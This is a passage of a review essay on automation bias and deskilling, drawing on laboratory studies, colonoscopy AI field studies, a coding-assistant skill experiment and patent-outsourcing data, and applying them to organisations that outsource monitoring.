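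The same kind of help did the most harm when the automation failed. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, another report on a control task with 30 people, Endsley and Kaber (1999) found that people recovered worse from a failure if the computer had been carrying out the actions for them. The arrangement that worked best in normal operation was therefore a poor one when the automation failed, much as in Gan and Gan's model, although nobody in the experiment had time to lose any skill.

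People have to respond to boxes on a screen within seconds, while an IT team that loses its monitoring usually has hours to work out what is happening. The IT team should find it easier to catch up after an interruption, provided its members still know how to read the logs. Experienced pilots may be a better comparison. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites Casner and colleagues (2014), who found that cockpit automation had left pilots' manual skills largely intact but had done more damage to their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. A client needs these same abilities when its monitor fails.

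### Rare faults

A good monitor changes the job of the people who check after it, because it makes faults rarer. If 1% of cases contain a fault and the monitor removes nine out of ten of these faults, about one case in a thousand still has a fault.

People are bad at finding rare things, even without a machine. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found a similar effect in experts in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. They slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service, spread over nine months so that cancers stayed rare. The service missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists then read all 100 mammograms in a session where half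 the cases had cancer, and missed 12%.

Much of this comes from a higher threshold for raising an alarm. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people searching for rare targets flag fewer real targets and also fewer harmless items. The earlier checker flags 84% of real errors and 16% of harmless cases. Raising the threshold by one unit lowers those figures to 50% and 2.3%, so the checker misses about three times as many errors even though d′ has not changed. A higher threshold is partly sensible, since most alarms about a very rare fault will be false. But searchers also stop sooner and look at fewer objects, and lowering the threshold would not help them catch targets they never looked at.

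Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reverse the change in threshold, and only one improved detection. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists having two people search together and forcing people to slow down among the failures. The successful method inserted bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but it also increased false alarms.

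This research fits poorly with the flight simulation, where people did no better when the monitor missed seven faults per ten-minute block than when it missed two. The most likely reason is that even two faults in ten minutes is frequent. Screening in North America finds three or four cancers per thousand women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, and a client whose provider misses one serious intrusion a year is looking for something much rarer.

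### When the advice is wrong

Monitors that give advice can mislead people as well as make them less watchful. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a standard category, from clearly normal to highly suspicious. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. The researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

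| Readers | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the advice was right, experience made almost no difference to accuracy. When it was wrong, the most experienced readers were correct more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still got more than half of these cases wrong. The table compares different mammograms, so it does not show the readers' accuracy without advice. The supposed AI was wrong on 30% of the later cases, a high error rate for a product that a hospital would buy. A more accurate product would mislead readers less often, but they might also trust it more.

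For outsourced monitoring, what people do when the machine gives no warning matters even more than what they do when it gives bad advice. Lyell and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested both with 120 medical students in their last two years of training, who prescribed for nine invented patients. The software sometimes warned correctly about a dangerous prescription, sometimes failed to warn about one, and sometimes warned about a safe one. In the simpler cases, students missed over a third fewer prescribing errors with correct warnings than with no alert software, and about a third more when the software failed to warn them.

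The students therefore did worse with a program that gave no warning than with no program at all. This supports the earlier suspicion that when a machine fails silently, people miss problems they have the skill to detect. Many students also acted on false warnings. Harder cases and interruptions did not change the bias, which is surprising if a shortage of attention causes it. Qualified doctors might do better, but the mammogram results give little reason to expect them to be immune.

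### The recruiters

Economic models predict that people will put in less effort when a machine is more accurate. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard Business School tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), an experiment with 181 professional recruiters. Each assessed 44 job applications with recommendations from an AI. Some had an AI that was right about 85% of the time, and others had one that was right about 75%.

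Recruiters with the better AI made less accurate assessments. They spent less time on each application and were more likely to simply accept the AI's recommendation. Those with the worse AI put in more effort and got better at working with it. This fits the argument by Susan Athey and the Wharton researchers that a less reliable system is sometimes preferable.

The result cannot hold at every level of accuracy. A recruiter who accepts every recommendation from an AI that is right 99% of the time will also be right 99% of the time, and a recruiter using the 75% system is unlikely to match that, however alert they are. The finding matters most for AI that is accurate enough for people to relax but still makes mistakes they could have caught. A monitor could be in that range for one kind of attack and far more accurate for another.

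The differences came mainly from the more experienced recruiters, whereas experience had helped the radiologists resist bad advice. One possible reason is that experienced recruiters had more to contribute, so their performance suffered more when they put in less effort.

### When a person and a machine do better together

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better.

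The average combines experiments with very different results. Margondai and colleagues point out that 97.7% of the variation between them was more than chance would explain. Most of the experiments also predate today's language models, and many used simple systems that sort cases into categories.

Monitoring also differs from most of these tasks, in which the person makes the final decision and can overrule a correct AI. When people and a monitor can each raise an alarm separately, a careless person adds little but cannot lower detection below what the monitor achieves alone. Even the inattentive group in the flight simulation raised detection from 72% to about 81%. A person can reduce the monitor's detection only when they can dismiss its alerts, as a doctor can with a sepsis warning. A client that lets its staff dismiss alerts gains protection against false alarms but risks losing some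 of the real ones.

### After the aid is removed

In most of these experiments, people did worse while a machine was helping them, and the researchers did not test them alone afterwards. In a few trials, researchers did test people alone, and the results fall into two groups that are easy to confuse.

When an aid is taken away, people sometimes lose only the benefit it gave them. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) cites a study by Wu and colleagues in which AI improved people's work on office writing tasks, but the improvement did not carry over to later tasks they did alone. It also cites a study by Wiles and colleagues, who gave AI to consultants without technical training. The consultants could do data science with the AI but not after it was removed, so the researchers compared it to an "exoskeleton". Neither finding shows that anyone became less able than before.

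In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published a trial with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Students who practised with GPT-4 solved 48% more of the practice problems than students without it, according to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026). They then scored 17% lower on an exam taken without AI. Their teachers could easily have mistaken the practice results for learning. A version of the tutor that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the loss.

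AI can also build skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a 2026 trial in which 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by about one standard deviation on most measures. But these people did the work and the AI checked it, the reverse of a client's staff supervising an automated monitor.

Evidence from older technology is somewhat reassuring. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. But a student using a calculator still decides what to calculate, while a language model can make that decision too. Margondai and colleagues leave open whether this changes the outcome.

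### Learning a programming library

Shen and Tamkin ran the experiment that comes closest to testing the skill of catching a machine's errors. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, and Shen did the research in the company's fellowship programme. They recruited 52 software developers who wrote Python every week but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and produce complete, correct solutions. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, and then took a quiz on it without AI.

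The developers who had used AI scored an average of 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, or about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Shen and Tamkin report the gap as 17%, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The developers with AI were not significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing to the assistant. But everyone with AI finished both programs, while four of the 26 developers without it ran out of time.

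The gap was largest in debugging, the ability to find out why code is wrong, and smallest in reading code, which both groups had practised. Developers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned. This is plausible and matches the assumption in Singh and colleagues' model that workers learn from failures, but the comparison between types of question was exploratory.

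Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted the developers with AI by how they had used it.

| How developers used the assistant | Number of people | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts, and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
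| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

Weighted by the number of people in each row, the top three rows average 69%, roughly the level of the developers without AI, and the bottom three average 33%. On this evidence, using AI did not by itself prevent learning. The two people in the top row, like those in the fourth, had the assistant write their code, but then took a few more minutes to understand it.

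These groups are tiny, and the developers chose how to use the assistant. Curious people may ask more questions and also learn more, and people who are already lost may keep asking for fixes. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) concludes from the random assignment that access to AI lowered the average score, but treats the comparison between ways of using it as only descriptive. If an employer required everyone to ask follow-up questions, their scores might not reach 86%.

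The assistant is also dated. Current coding agents can do long tasks with few instructions, so using one is more like having the assistant write everything than like asking it about concepts. Shen and Tamkin expect such tools to reduce learning more, but did not test them.

This experiment bears most directly on new staff who join once the monitor is in place, because none of the developers had the skill to begin with. The quiz came straight after the programming, so the experiment does not show whether the gap would last. Developers who had used AI might catch up the first time a Trio program broke at work, or they might hand that problem to the AI too and fall further behind. The field evidence on doctors covers months of use but lacks random assignment.

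Experiments on individuals also leave out most of how an organisation works. A company can have one engineer who understands Trio and forty who ask that engineer for help, so the average quiz score is weak evidence of whether anybody would notice a fault. Colleagues also review each other's work, and people who know a mistake could harm a patient may check more carefully than volunteers watching gauges.

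Shen and Tamkin had difficulty even measuring what people can do alone. In their first pilot study, 35% of the developers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After explicit warnings, about a quarter still did. They had to move to another recruitment platform, where they could record participants' screens.

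## Clinical field studies: doctors' unaided detection after using AI

Colonoscopy clinics can find out more easily than most employers how well people work without AI, because they can switch the AI off on some days and they record every examination. In a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for growths and removes those that might turn into cancer. Detection software analyses the same video and marks anything that looks like a growth.

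Adenomas are the most important growths to find during a colonoscopy. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to die of bowel cancer later, as Dominitz, Gawron and McKee note in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (2026).

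### Four clinics in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced detection software in late 2021. The clinics were part of a trial in which the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. They excluded each clinic's first 100 examinations after its arrival to give the doctors time to get used to it.

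The examinations were done by 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience. Before AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 (22.4%). This fall of 6.0 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, but the true fall could be much smaller or larger (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (95% interval 0.53 to 0.89).

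The detection rate fell at all four clinics. Among the five female doctors it fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and among the fourteen men from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The women did about a quarter of the examinations but accounted for about two-thirds of the drop in detections. The rate also fell most at the clinics where it had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which a group that has done unusually well, partly by luck, does less well the next time.

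The doctors found advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, about as often as before (0.062 and 0.063 per examination). They found six cancers before and eight after. These numbers are small, but they suggest any extra misses were mostly less dangerous growths.

### The days with AI

A detection rate also depends on how many patients have adenomas. Suppose 40% of patients have at least one and a doctor finds one in 71% of those patients. The doctor's detection rate is 28.4%. If only 31.5% of the next group have an adenoma, the rate will fall to 22.4% even if the doctor performs just as well. The true number of adenomas in the Polish patients is unknown, so the study cannot show directly how many the doctors missed.

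On days when the AI was on, doctors found adenomas in 186 of 734 examinations, or 25.3%. That is higher than the 22.4% they found without it in the same months, but lower than the 28.4% from before the clinics had any AI. In an earlier randomised trial, this software had raised detection by about a fifth. The same gain would have taken these doctors from 28.4% to about 34%.

Counting both kinds of day, the clinics' overall rate fell from 28.4% to 24.0%. If the AI caused this, the clinics found less after installing a monitor than they had without one. That would be worse than any outcome in Gan and Gan's illustration, where the client with the better monitor does worse only when the monitor is down.

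Whatever lowered the rate therefore seems to have affected the days with AI as well. The cause could be lost skill, a habit of looking less carefully, or a change in the patients or working conditions. There is good reason to suspect such a change. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which let the clinics take more people from the waiting list for diagnostic examinations. They did 1,382 of these in the three months after the AI arrived, compared with 795 in the three months before.

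The later patients examined without AI were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for these differences barely changed the result. But the adjustment used only two age groups, under 60 and 60 or over, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. People further down a waiting list may also differ in ways that nobody recorded.

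It is also unclear whether the doctors were busier, because the extra examinations may have replaced screening ones, which the study left out. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the camera, which would show whether they were rushing.

A comparison clinic that never received AI would have made the Polish result much easier to interpret. Dominitz and colleagues had 97 such sites in their study of American veterans' hospitals and clinics, in which another 42 sites, chosen at random, received detection devices. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the sites with devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the comparison sites. If having AI available usually made doctors so much worse that overall detection fell, it should have fallen at the sites with devices too. This makes it more plausible that a change in patients or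 conditions explains at least part of the Polish result.

The American study does not show what happened to unaided detection, which could have fallen while the overall rate rose. Dominitz and colleagues say the effect on doctors' skill remains undetermined.

Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that many randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI. These trials compare examinations with and without AI at the same clinics, so their results would be inflated if using AI makes doctors worse on the days without it. The American study largely avoids this problem because its comparison doctors worked at other sites. It found a net gain of about 5 points, compared with an average of 8 points across 20 randomised trials. The trials may therefore exaggerate the benefit, although they also differed in their patients and software.

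### Lost skill or reduced effort

Even if AI did cause the fall in detection in the Polish study, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. The doctors had decades of practice and still did about half of their diagnostic examinations without AI, so they are unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like. They did 648 unaided diagnostic examinations in the later period, not drastically fewer than the 795 in the earlier one, although the suspended screening examinations would widen the gap.

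Budzyń and colleagues argue that the doctors' performance had not drifted for reasons unrelated to AI, because the skills of such experienced people are unlikely to change much in a short time. But that is equally a reason to doubt that AI eroded those skills. Their explanation is that the doctors became less motivated and less focused, which is a change in effort rather than skill.

Comparing three months before with three months after cannot separate lost skill from reduced effort, because either would lower the detection rate. Researchers would need to change the doctors' effort without giving them time to relearn anything, for example by announcing that an expert would review every video from Monday. If the rate recovered within days, that would show the doctors had kept their skill.

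Eye movements might also help explain the Polish study's result. In a letter about the study, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance during inspection when AI was helping. They suspect that doctors wait for the software's marks instead of searching systematically. This fits the laboratory evidence on complacency, but it describes doctors working with the AI on. It could explain the Polish result only if the doctors kept the habit on days when they knew the AI was off, as the volunteers in the flight simulation may have done.

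In another letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more benign interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors who can rely on the software to spot growths may pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel lining and deciding what to do about what they find. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is missing or wrong. The idea is reasonable, but the Polish figures do not support it. If doctors had been exposing more of the lining, they should have found more adenomas on the days with AI than they had before it arrived, and they did not.

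Levartovsky and Kopylov also point out that the detection rate leaves out sessile serrated lesions, another kind of growth that can lead to cancer. These lesions look quite different from ordinary adenomas. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agree that a loss of skill might be greater for these lesions, which take more mental effort to detect. They say their study generates hypotheses, and that better studies must now determine whether the effect is real.

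*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, classes the Polish study's finding as a "signal", meaning that it rests on a single study or on a design open to other explanations. This is a better summary than the one in news coverage, which was less cautious. Lenharo (2026) wrote in *Is AI ruining our skills?* that the study "shows how quickly AI tools can erode human abilities".

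### Three years in Yokohama

A Japanese study with a much longer follow-up found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at one hospital in Yokohama from January 2021 to December 2023. The hospital installed detection software in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the two kinds of room. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it.

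Okumura and colleagues studied 53 doctors, according to the journal's *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). They classed doctors as high detectors if their adenoma detection rate was at least 25% before the AI was introduced, and as low detectors otherwise. They tracked performance with a cumulative sum, a running total that goes up or down after each examination depending on whether the doctor found an adenoma. A steady change in its slope shows that a doctor is getting better or worse.

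Both groups improved when using AI. Without it, the high detectors kept improving, while the low detectors showed no significant change. An editorial in the same journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), called this the "first robust evidence" that long-term use does not deskill doctors, and suggested that such use may even teach doctors who are already good at detection.

The first of these conclusions is better supported than the second. Every doctor worked at a hospital with AI, so the study cannot show how much the high detectors would have improved over three years without it. Ordinary experience might explain all their progress, or it might have hidden a small loss caused by the AI. The editorial acknowledges that the study covers a single hospital and that developers of the software were among its authors. But it weakens its comparison with the Polish study by claiming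 that the fall there was greatest among less experienced doctors, when every doctor in that study was highly experienced.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese results, notes that doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often in the examinations without AI. The rate of invasive cancer was more than twice as high in those examinations. The letter suggests that the software may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones.

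It seems unlikely that trained doctors overlooked half of all invasive cancers because a program was marking tiny growths elsewhere. It is at least as plausible that the patients in the two kinds of room differed in a way that the matching failed to remove. Such a difference would also make the hospital's unaided detection rate harder to interpret.

The letter's stronger point is that a hospital using the software could have a rising adenoma detection rate and no fewer cancers. The rate probably predicts cancer because it reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the bowel. Software can raise it by pointing out tiny adenomas already in view, without making the doctor any more thorough.

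### Taking the AI away

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when doctors stop using AI altogether. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in total before using AI, while using it, and after they stopped. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

They measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found at least one growth that the doctor judged to be 5 mm or larger. This measure is quicker to record than the adenoma detection rate because it does not depend on laboratory results.

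| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. Their detection rate afterwards looks higher than at the start, but their patients in the last phase were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, a condition associated with fewer detections. After adjustment, the gain almost vanished, with an odds ratio of 1.03. The experienced doctors' detection rate did not change significantly in any phase. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the benefit of AI to last after doctors stopped using it, but found neither lasting improvement nor loss.

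This is reassuring, but the trial could have missed a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio comparing the last phase with the first was 0.93 (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12). At the lower end, their detection rate would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large a drop as in the Polish study. An odds ratio of 0.8 is within both studies' intervals. Three of the inexperienced doctors also did fewer than 30 examinations each in the last phase.

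The Norwegian measure could also have hidden a loss, since it leaves out growths smaller than 5 mm. The Polish doctors' detection of advanced adenomas held steady, so if they became worse at finding anything, it may have been these small growths.

### Practising with an AI tutor

AI could still improve unaided skill if it taught people what to look for. *Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025) studied eight trainee radiologists in Italy who scored the severity of COVID-19 pneumonia on chest X-rays from 0 to 18. Each trainee read 50 X-rays without AI, 50 with an AI score available on request, and 50 with the AI score always on the screen.

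With AI, the trainees made smaller errors and agreed more with one another. The agreement index rose from 0.665 without AI to 0.813 when the AI was always on. When the AI's score was optional, they asked for it in 70% of cases. When the AI was wrong by two or three points, the trainees' errors also grew. When it was wrong by more than three, they followed it less closely, and their average error stayed below three points. They seem to have been able to reject clearly absurd scores but not moderately wrong ones.

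These results don't show that the trainees became more skilled, because Savardi and colleagues did not test them without AI after they had used it. The improvement may have lasted only while the AI's score was on the screen.

Other studies use AI specifically for teaching. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, a review, describes an experiment in which 12 trainees learned to classify breast ultrasound images. After training, those who had learned with computer assistance scored 52 on average, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. The groups were very small, but the result suggests that computer assistance can partly replace a teacher.

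Another review, *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, reports that medical students became better at identifying hip fractures after training with AI, especially those who had started with low scores. In a second study, students who used AI to learn to read chest X-rays did no better than a control group. The hip-fracture students practised on 100 cases, while the chest X-ray students practised on only 15 and used less accurate software. Training with AI may therefore work well when the software is accurate and students get plenty of practice.

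### Why the colonoscopy results differ

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference between Norway and Poland. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any harmful effect might fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, the effect was probably a change in attention, because lost skill would take longer to recover. But the Yokohama doctors also kept using AI throughout, and their unaided detection did not fall.

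Length of exposure does not explain the pattern either. If skill erodes gradually, three years of AI use in Yokohama should have reduced unaided detection more than three months in Poland. A temporary dip while doctors adjust to new software could fit both results, but nobody has shown that such a dip occurs.

Experience might matter, but not in a simple way. Experienced doctors got worse in Poland but not in Norway. Detection rates fell most at the Polish clinics that started with the highest rates, whereas in Yokohama the doctors with the highest starting rates improved.

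One possible difference is how much the doctors relied on the software. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more growths with it than without it, so they may have largely ignored it, in which case it was unlikely to change how they worked without it. heise online's *Colonoscopy study* reports that a randomised study in German private practices also found no measurable benefit for experienced specialists.

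Feedback may matter more than experience. After removing a growth, a doctor can learn from the laboratory whether it was an adenoma, but nobody tells them about the growths they missed. Detection software can do this by marking a growth in a fold of the bowel that the doctor has already inspected without seeing anything. If the mark appears before the doctor has looked, they learn much less, because they never find out whether they would have seen the growth themselves.

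The same program could therefore teach one doctor but do the searching for another. Savardi and colleagues' trainees said they would rather see the AI's score after forming their own view, which should help them learn from the score. The explanation also fits Shen and Tamkin's experiment, in which the developers who did best on the quiz had used AI to understand the code. It remains untested, because none of the three colonoscopy studies compared different ways of using the software.

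These studies give little reason to think that experienced doctors lose the ability to detect growths within months. They do not rule out a modest loss of attention, and they provide little evidence about doctors who train with AI from the beginning. Even the inexperienced Norwegian doctors had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, and the Yokohama study excluded examinations by novices. Calafiore (2026) reports in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* that an editorial published with the American study warns that AI may hide a trainee's weak skills until it is taken away.

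### The hospital as a client

Doctors knew that the AI was off during all the unaided examinations in these studies, so the examinations resemble recognised interruptions. Nobody tested what would happen in a silent failure, for example if an update stopped the software from marking flat growths while its "on" light stayed lit.

Someone at a hospital has to notice such a failure, though not every doctor needs to. The hospital could track the detection rate, but a single clinic would struggle to see the problem quickly. Each Polish clinic contributed about 200 examinations in the three months before AI was introduced. With that many patients and a true rate of 28%, chance alone can easily move the result by 6 points in either direction, as much as the fall seen in the Polish study. A hospital group could combine figures from many clinics if it recorded which software version each one used.

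Budzyń and colleagues could make their comparison only because a trial had switched the AI off on some days. Hospitals that leave it on every day would have no unaided detection rate to examine.

Hospital leaders disagree about how much unaided skill clinicians need to keep. Eric Poon of Duke Health told a conference that everybody is uncomfortable when the AI is unavailable, and asked which skills clinicians need to retain (Tanner, *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, 2026). Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System, recalled worrying that young surgeons trained in keyhole surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. He said keyhole techniques improved over the next 15 to 20 years until surgeons could deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

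The same may happen with detection software, and some unaided skills may not be worth preserving. But a surgeon usually finds out quickly that an operation has gone wrong, whereas a missed adenoma may cause no symptoms for years. A hospital that relies on the software could therefore examine thousands of patients before anyone realised the software had stopped working properly.

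## Company data: what firms lose when they outsource technical work

Company records can capture the understanding that an organisation loses when people leave, if they show how much work a firm outsourced and how well it then did a related job itself. Tests of individual doctors or programmers don't measure this loss.

Reitzig and Wagner (2010), in *The Hidden Costs of Outsourcing*, used patent records to study whether European firms that handed their patent applications to outside lawyers became worse at noticing rivals' patents.

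### How patent work helps a firm notice rivals

Patent offices accept only inventions that are new and not obvious, so applicants have to search for "prior art", meaning everything already public that resembles the invention. During this search, a firm's own patent attorney learns which competitors are working on similar things. An outside lawyer learns this too, but usually doesn't know the firm's plans well enough to see which competitors matter.

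A firm that spots a threatening patent can ask the European Patent Office to cancel it through a procedure called opposition. This is fairly cheap, but the firm has to start it within nine months of the patent being granted. Reitzig and Wagner measured detection by counting the oppositions each firm filed in a year. They adjusted for the number of patents the firm itself applied for, as a rough guide to how much it cared about patents.

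The data cover 504 European firms, each with at least 100 applications between 1980 and 2001. On average, these firms sent just under half of their applications through outside lawyers and filed 1.75 oppositions a year. The main analysis covers 373 of the firms and 6,154 firm-years (one firm observed for one year). It leaves out firms whose yearly number of oppositions never varied, most of which never filed any.

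This measure has the same weakness as the adenoma detection rate, because nobody knows how many threats there were to find. A firm may also notice a rival's patent and decide not to oppose it. For example, firms with many patents can often settle disputes by trading licences, and Reitzig and Wagner found that such firms filed fewer oppositions. A drop in oppositions therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a firm is noticing fewer threats.

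### The size of the loss

Reitzig and Wagner estimate that a firm that moved from filing all its applications in-house to sending them all outside would file 27% fewer oppositions, or about eight where it used to file eleven. The published standard error implies a 95% interval of 18% to 35%. Each additional tenth of the work sent outside was associated with about 3% fewer oppositions. The loss did not seem to speed up beyond any particular level of outsourcing, so there was no obvious safe amount.

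The outsourced work itself, however, improved. In a separate analysis, Reitzig and Wagner found that the more firms used outside lawyers, the larger the share of their patent applications that succeeded, probably because the lawyers were specialists. A manager who judged the lawyers by the number of patents granted would have seen only this gain, because the loss was in a different task. The client in Gan and Gan's model foresees the loss of skill and accepts it, but here the client might never find out. By the same logic, a hospital that pays a company to run its servers but does its own monitoring might still get worse at noticing attacks on them.

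Reitzig and Wagner also adjusted for firms' use of outside lawyers in the oppositions themselves. Using them every time was associated with about 79% more oppositions than never using them. Specialists may be better at this work, or firms with many oppositions may run out of staff to handle them. If specialists do help, a client may lose less by hiring outsiders to handle the problems it finds than by outsourcing routine work, such as monitoring, through which it learns to recognize those problems.

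### Forgetting or missed learning

Detection could fall because a firm forgets what it used to know, or because it never learns about rivals that appear after it outsources. These problems need different remedies. Practising on old cases might maintain an analyst's skills, but it would teach them nothing about a method of attack that appeared last month.

Reitzig and Wagner devised a test to separate these explanations. A firm that files equal numbers of patents on batteries and pumps, for example, could outsource half of the work in two ways. It could hand over all the pump patents, leaving nobody in the firm working on pumps, or it could hand over half of each kind, so that its own attorneys keep some practice in both. If firms forget what they don't practise, a firm that splits both kinds should retain more knowledge.

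The researchers sorted applications into 30 fields of technology and scored how similar each firm's in-house mix was to its outsourced mix, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical mixes. They argue that missed learning would not produce the same pattern, because some fields change faster than others. A firm worried about missing new developments would want to keep more of the work from fast-changing fields in-house, regardless of what it outsourced.

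Firms with identical mixes filed about 8% more oppositions than firms with no overlap. Reitzig and Wagner conclude that forgetting explains at least part of the loss from outsourcing.

This is the weakest result in the study. The 95% interval runs from almost zero to 16%. The result became less stable when the researchers used only older patents, and some other checks did not support it. Other measures of forgetting gave results that the researchers call counterintuitive. The argument also has a gap. An attorney who still files some pump patents stays in practice and also keeps coming across new pump makers, so a similar mix should protect against missed learning as well as forgetting. The study's evidence that detection fell is much stronger than its evidence for the cause.

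In-house attorneys may have retained knowledge even if their firms forgot it. Reitzig and Wagner describe these attorneys as repositories of corporate memory, which a firm loses when it dismisses them. The two also suggest that firms forget faster than they learn, mainly because staff leave. If so, a client could lose ten years of learning in one round of redundancies, and refresher courses for the remaining staff would not restore it.

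### Keeping some of the work

A client can try keeping part of the work in-house without knowing why detection falls. The table compares ways of doing this using Reitzig and Wagner's estimates, with the expected number of oppositions set at 100 for a firm that files all its own applications.

| How the firm files its patents | Expected oppositions |
|---|---|
| All in-house | 100 |
| Half outside, keeping some work in every field | 92 |
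| Half outside, handing over whole fields | 85 |
| All outside | 73 |

Reitzig and Wagner stress that a similar in-house mix offsets only about 7%, compared with the 27% loss. But the 27% applies to a firm that outsources everything, which has no in-house mix to choose. For a firm that outsources half of its filing, keeping some work in every field reduces the expected loss from 15% to 8%.

The true benefit of a similar mix is uncertain because the interval is wide and because of how similarity was scored. Firms that did everything in-house and firms that did everything outside both received a score of 0, so the estimate partly compares firms that did some of each with firms at the two extremes. Some of the benefit may come simply from doing both.

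Suppose a hospital wants to outsource half of its network monitoring. It could give the provider the nights and keep the days, so that its own analysts still see every kind of system, or it could give the provider the radiology network and keep the rest. The patent data support the first plan, which would also let the hospital compare the provider's results with its own. If its analysts find several problems a month during the day and the provider finds none at night, the hospital should find out why.

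This plan costs more because two teams have to understand every system. Reitzig and Wagner acknowledge that splitting work this way looks inefficient. The plan also needs a reasonably large team, since two analysts can't stay in practice on thirty systems.

### Firms that know more than they make

Some firms keep knowledge about things they buy from others. *Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm* (Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt, 2001) examines this in the aircraft industry, where digital electronics were replacing hydromechanical control systems. According to Reitzig and Wagner, firms that outsourced too much of the supply missed the chance to learn how to fit the new controls into their aircraft. A firm could therefore have good reason to keep making some of its supply of a part, even if buying it all would be cheaper. In *Managing Knowledge in Loosely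 Coupled Networks* (2001), Brusoni and Prencipe argue more generally that firms know more about technology than they use in their own production.

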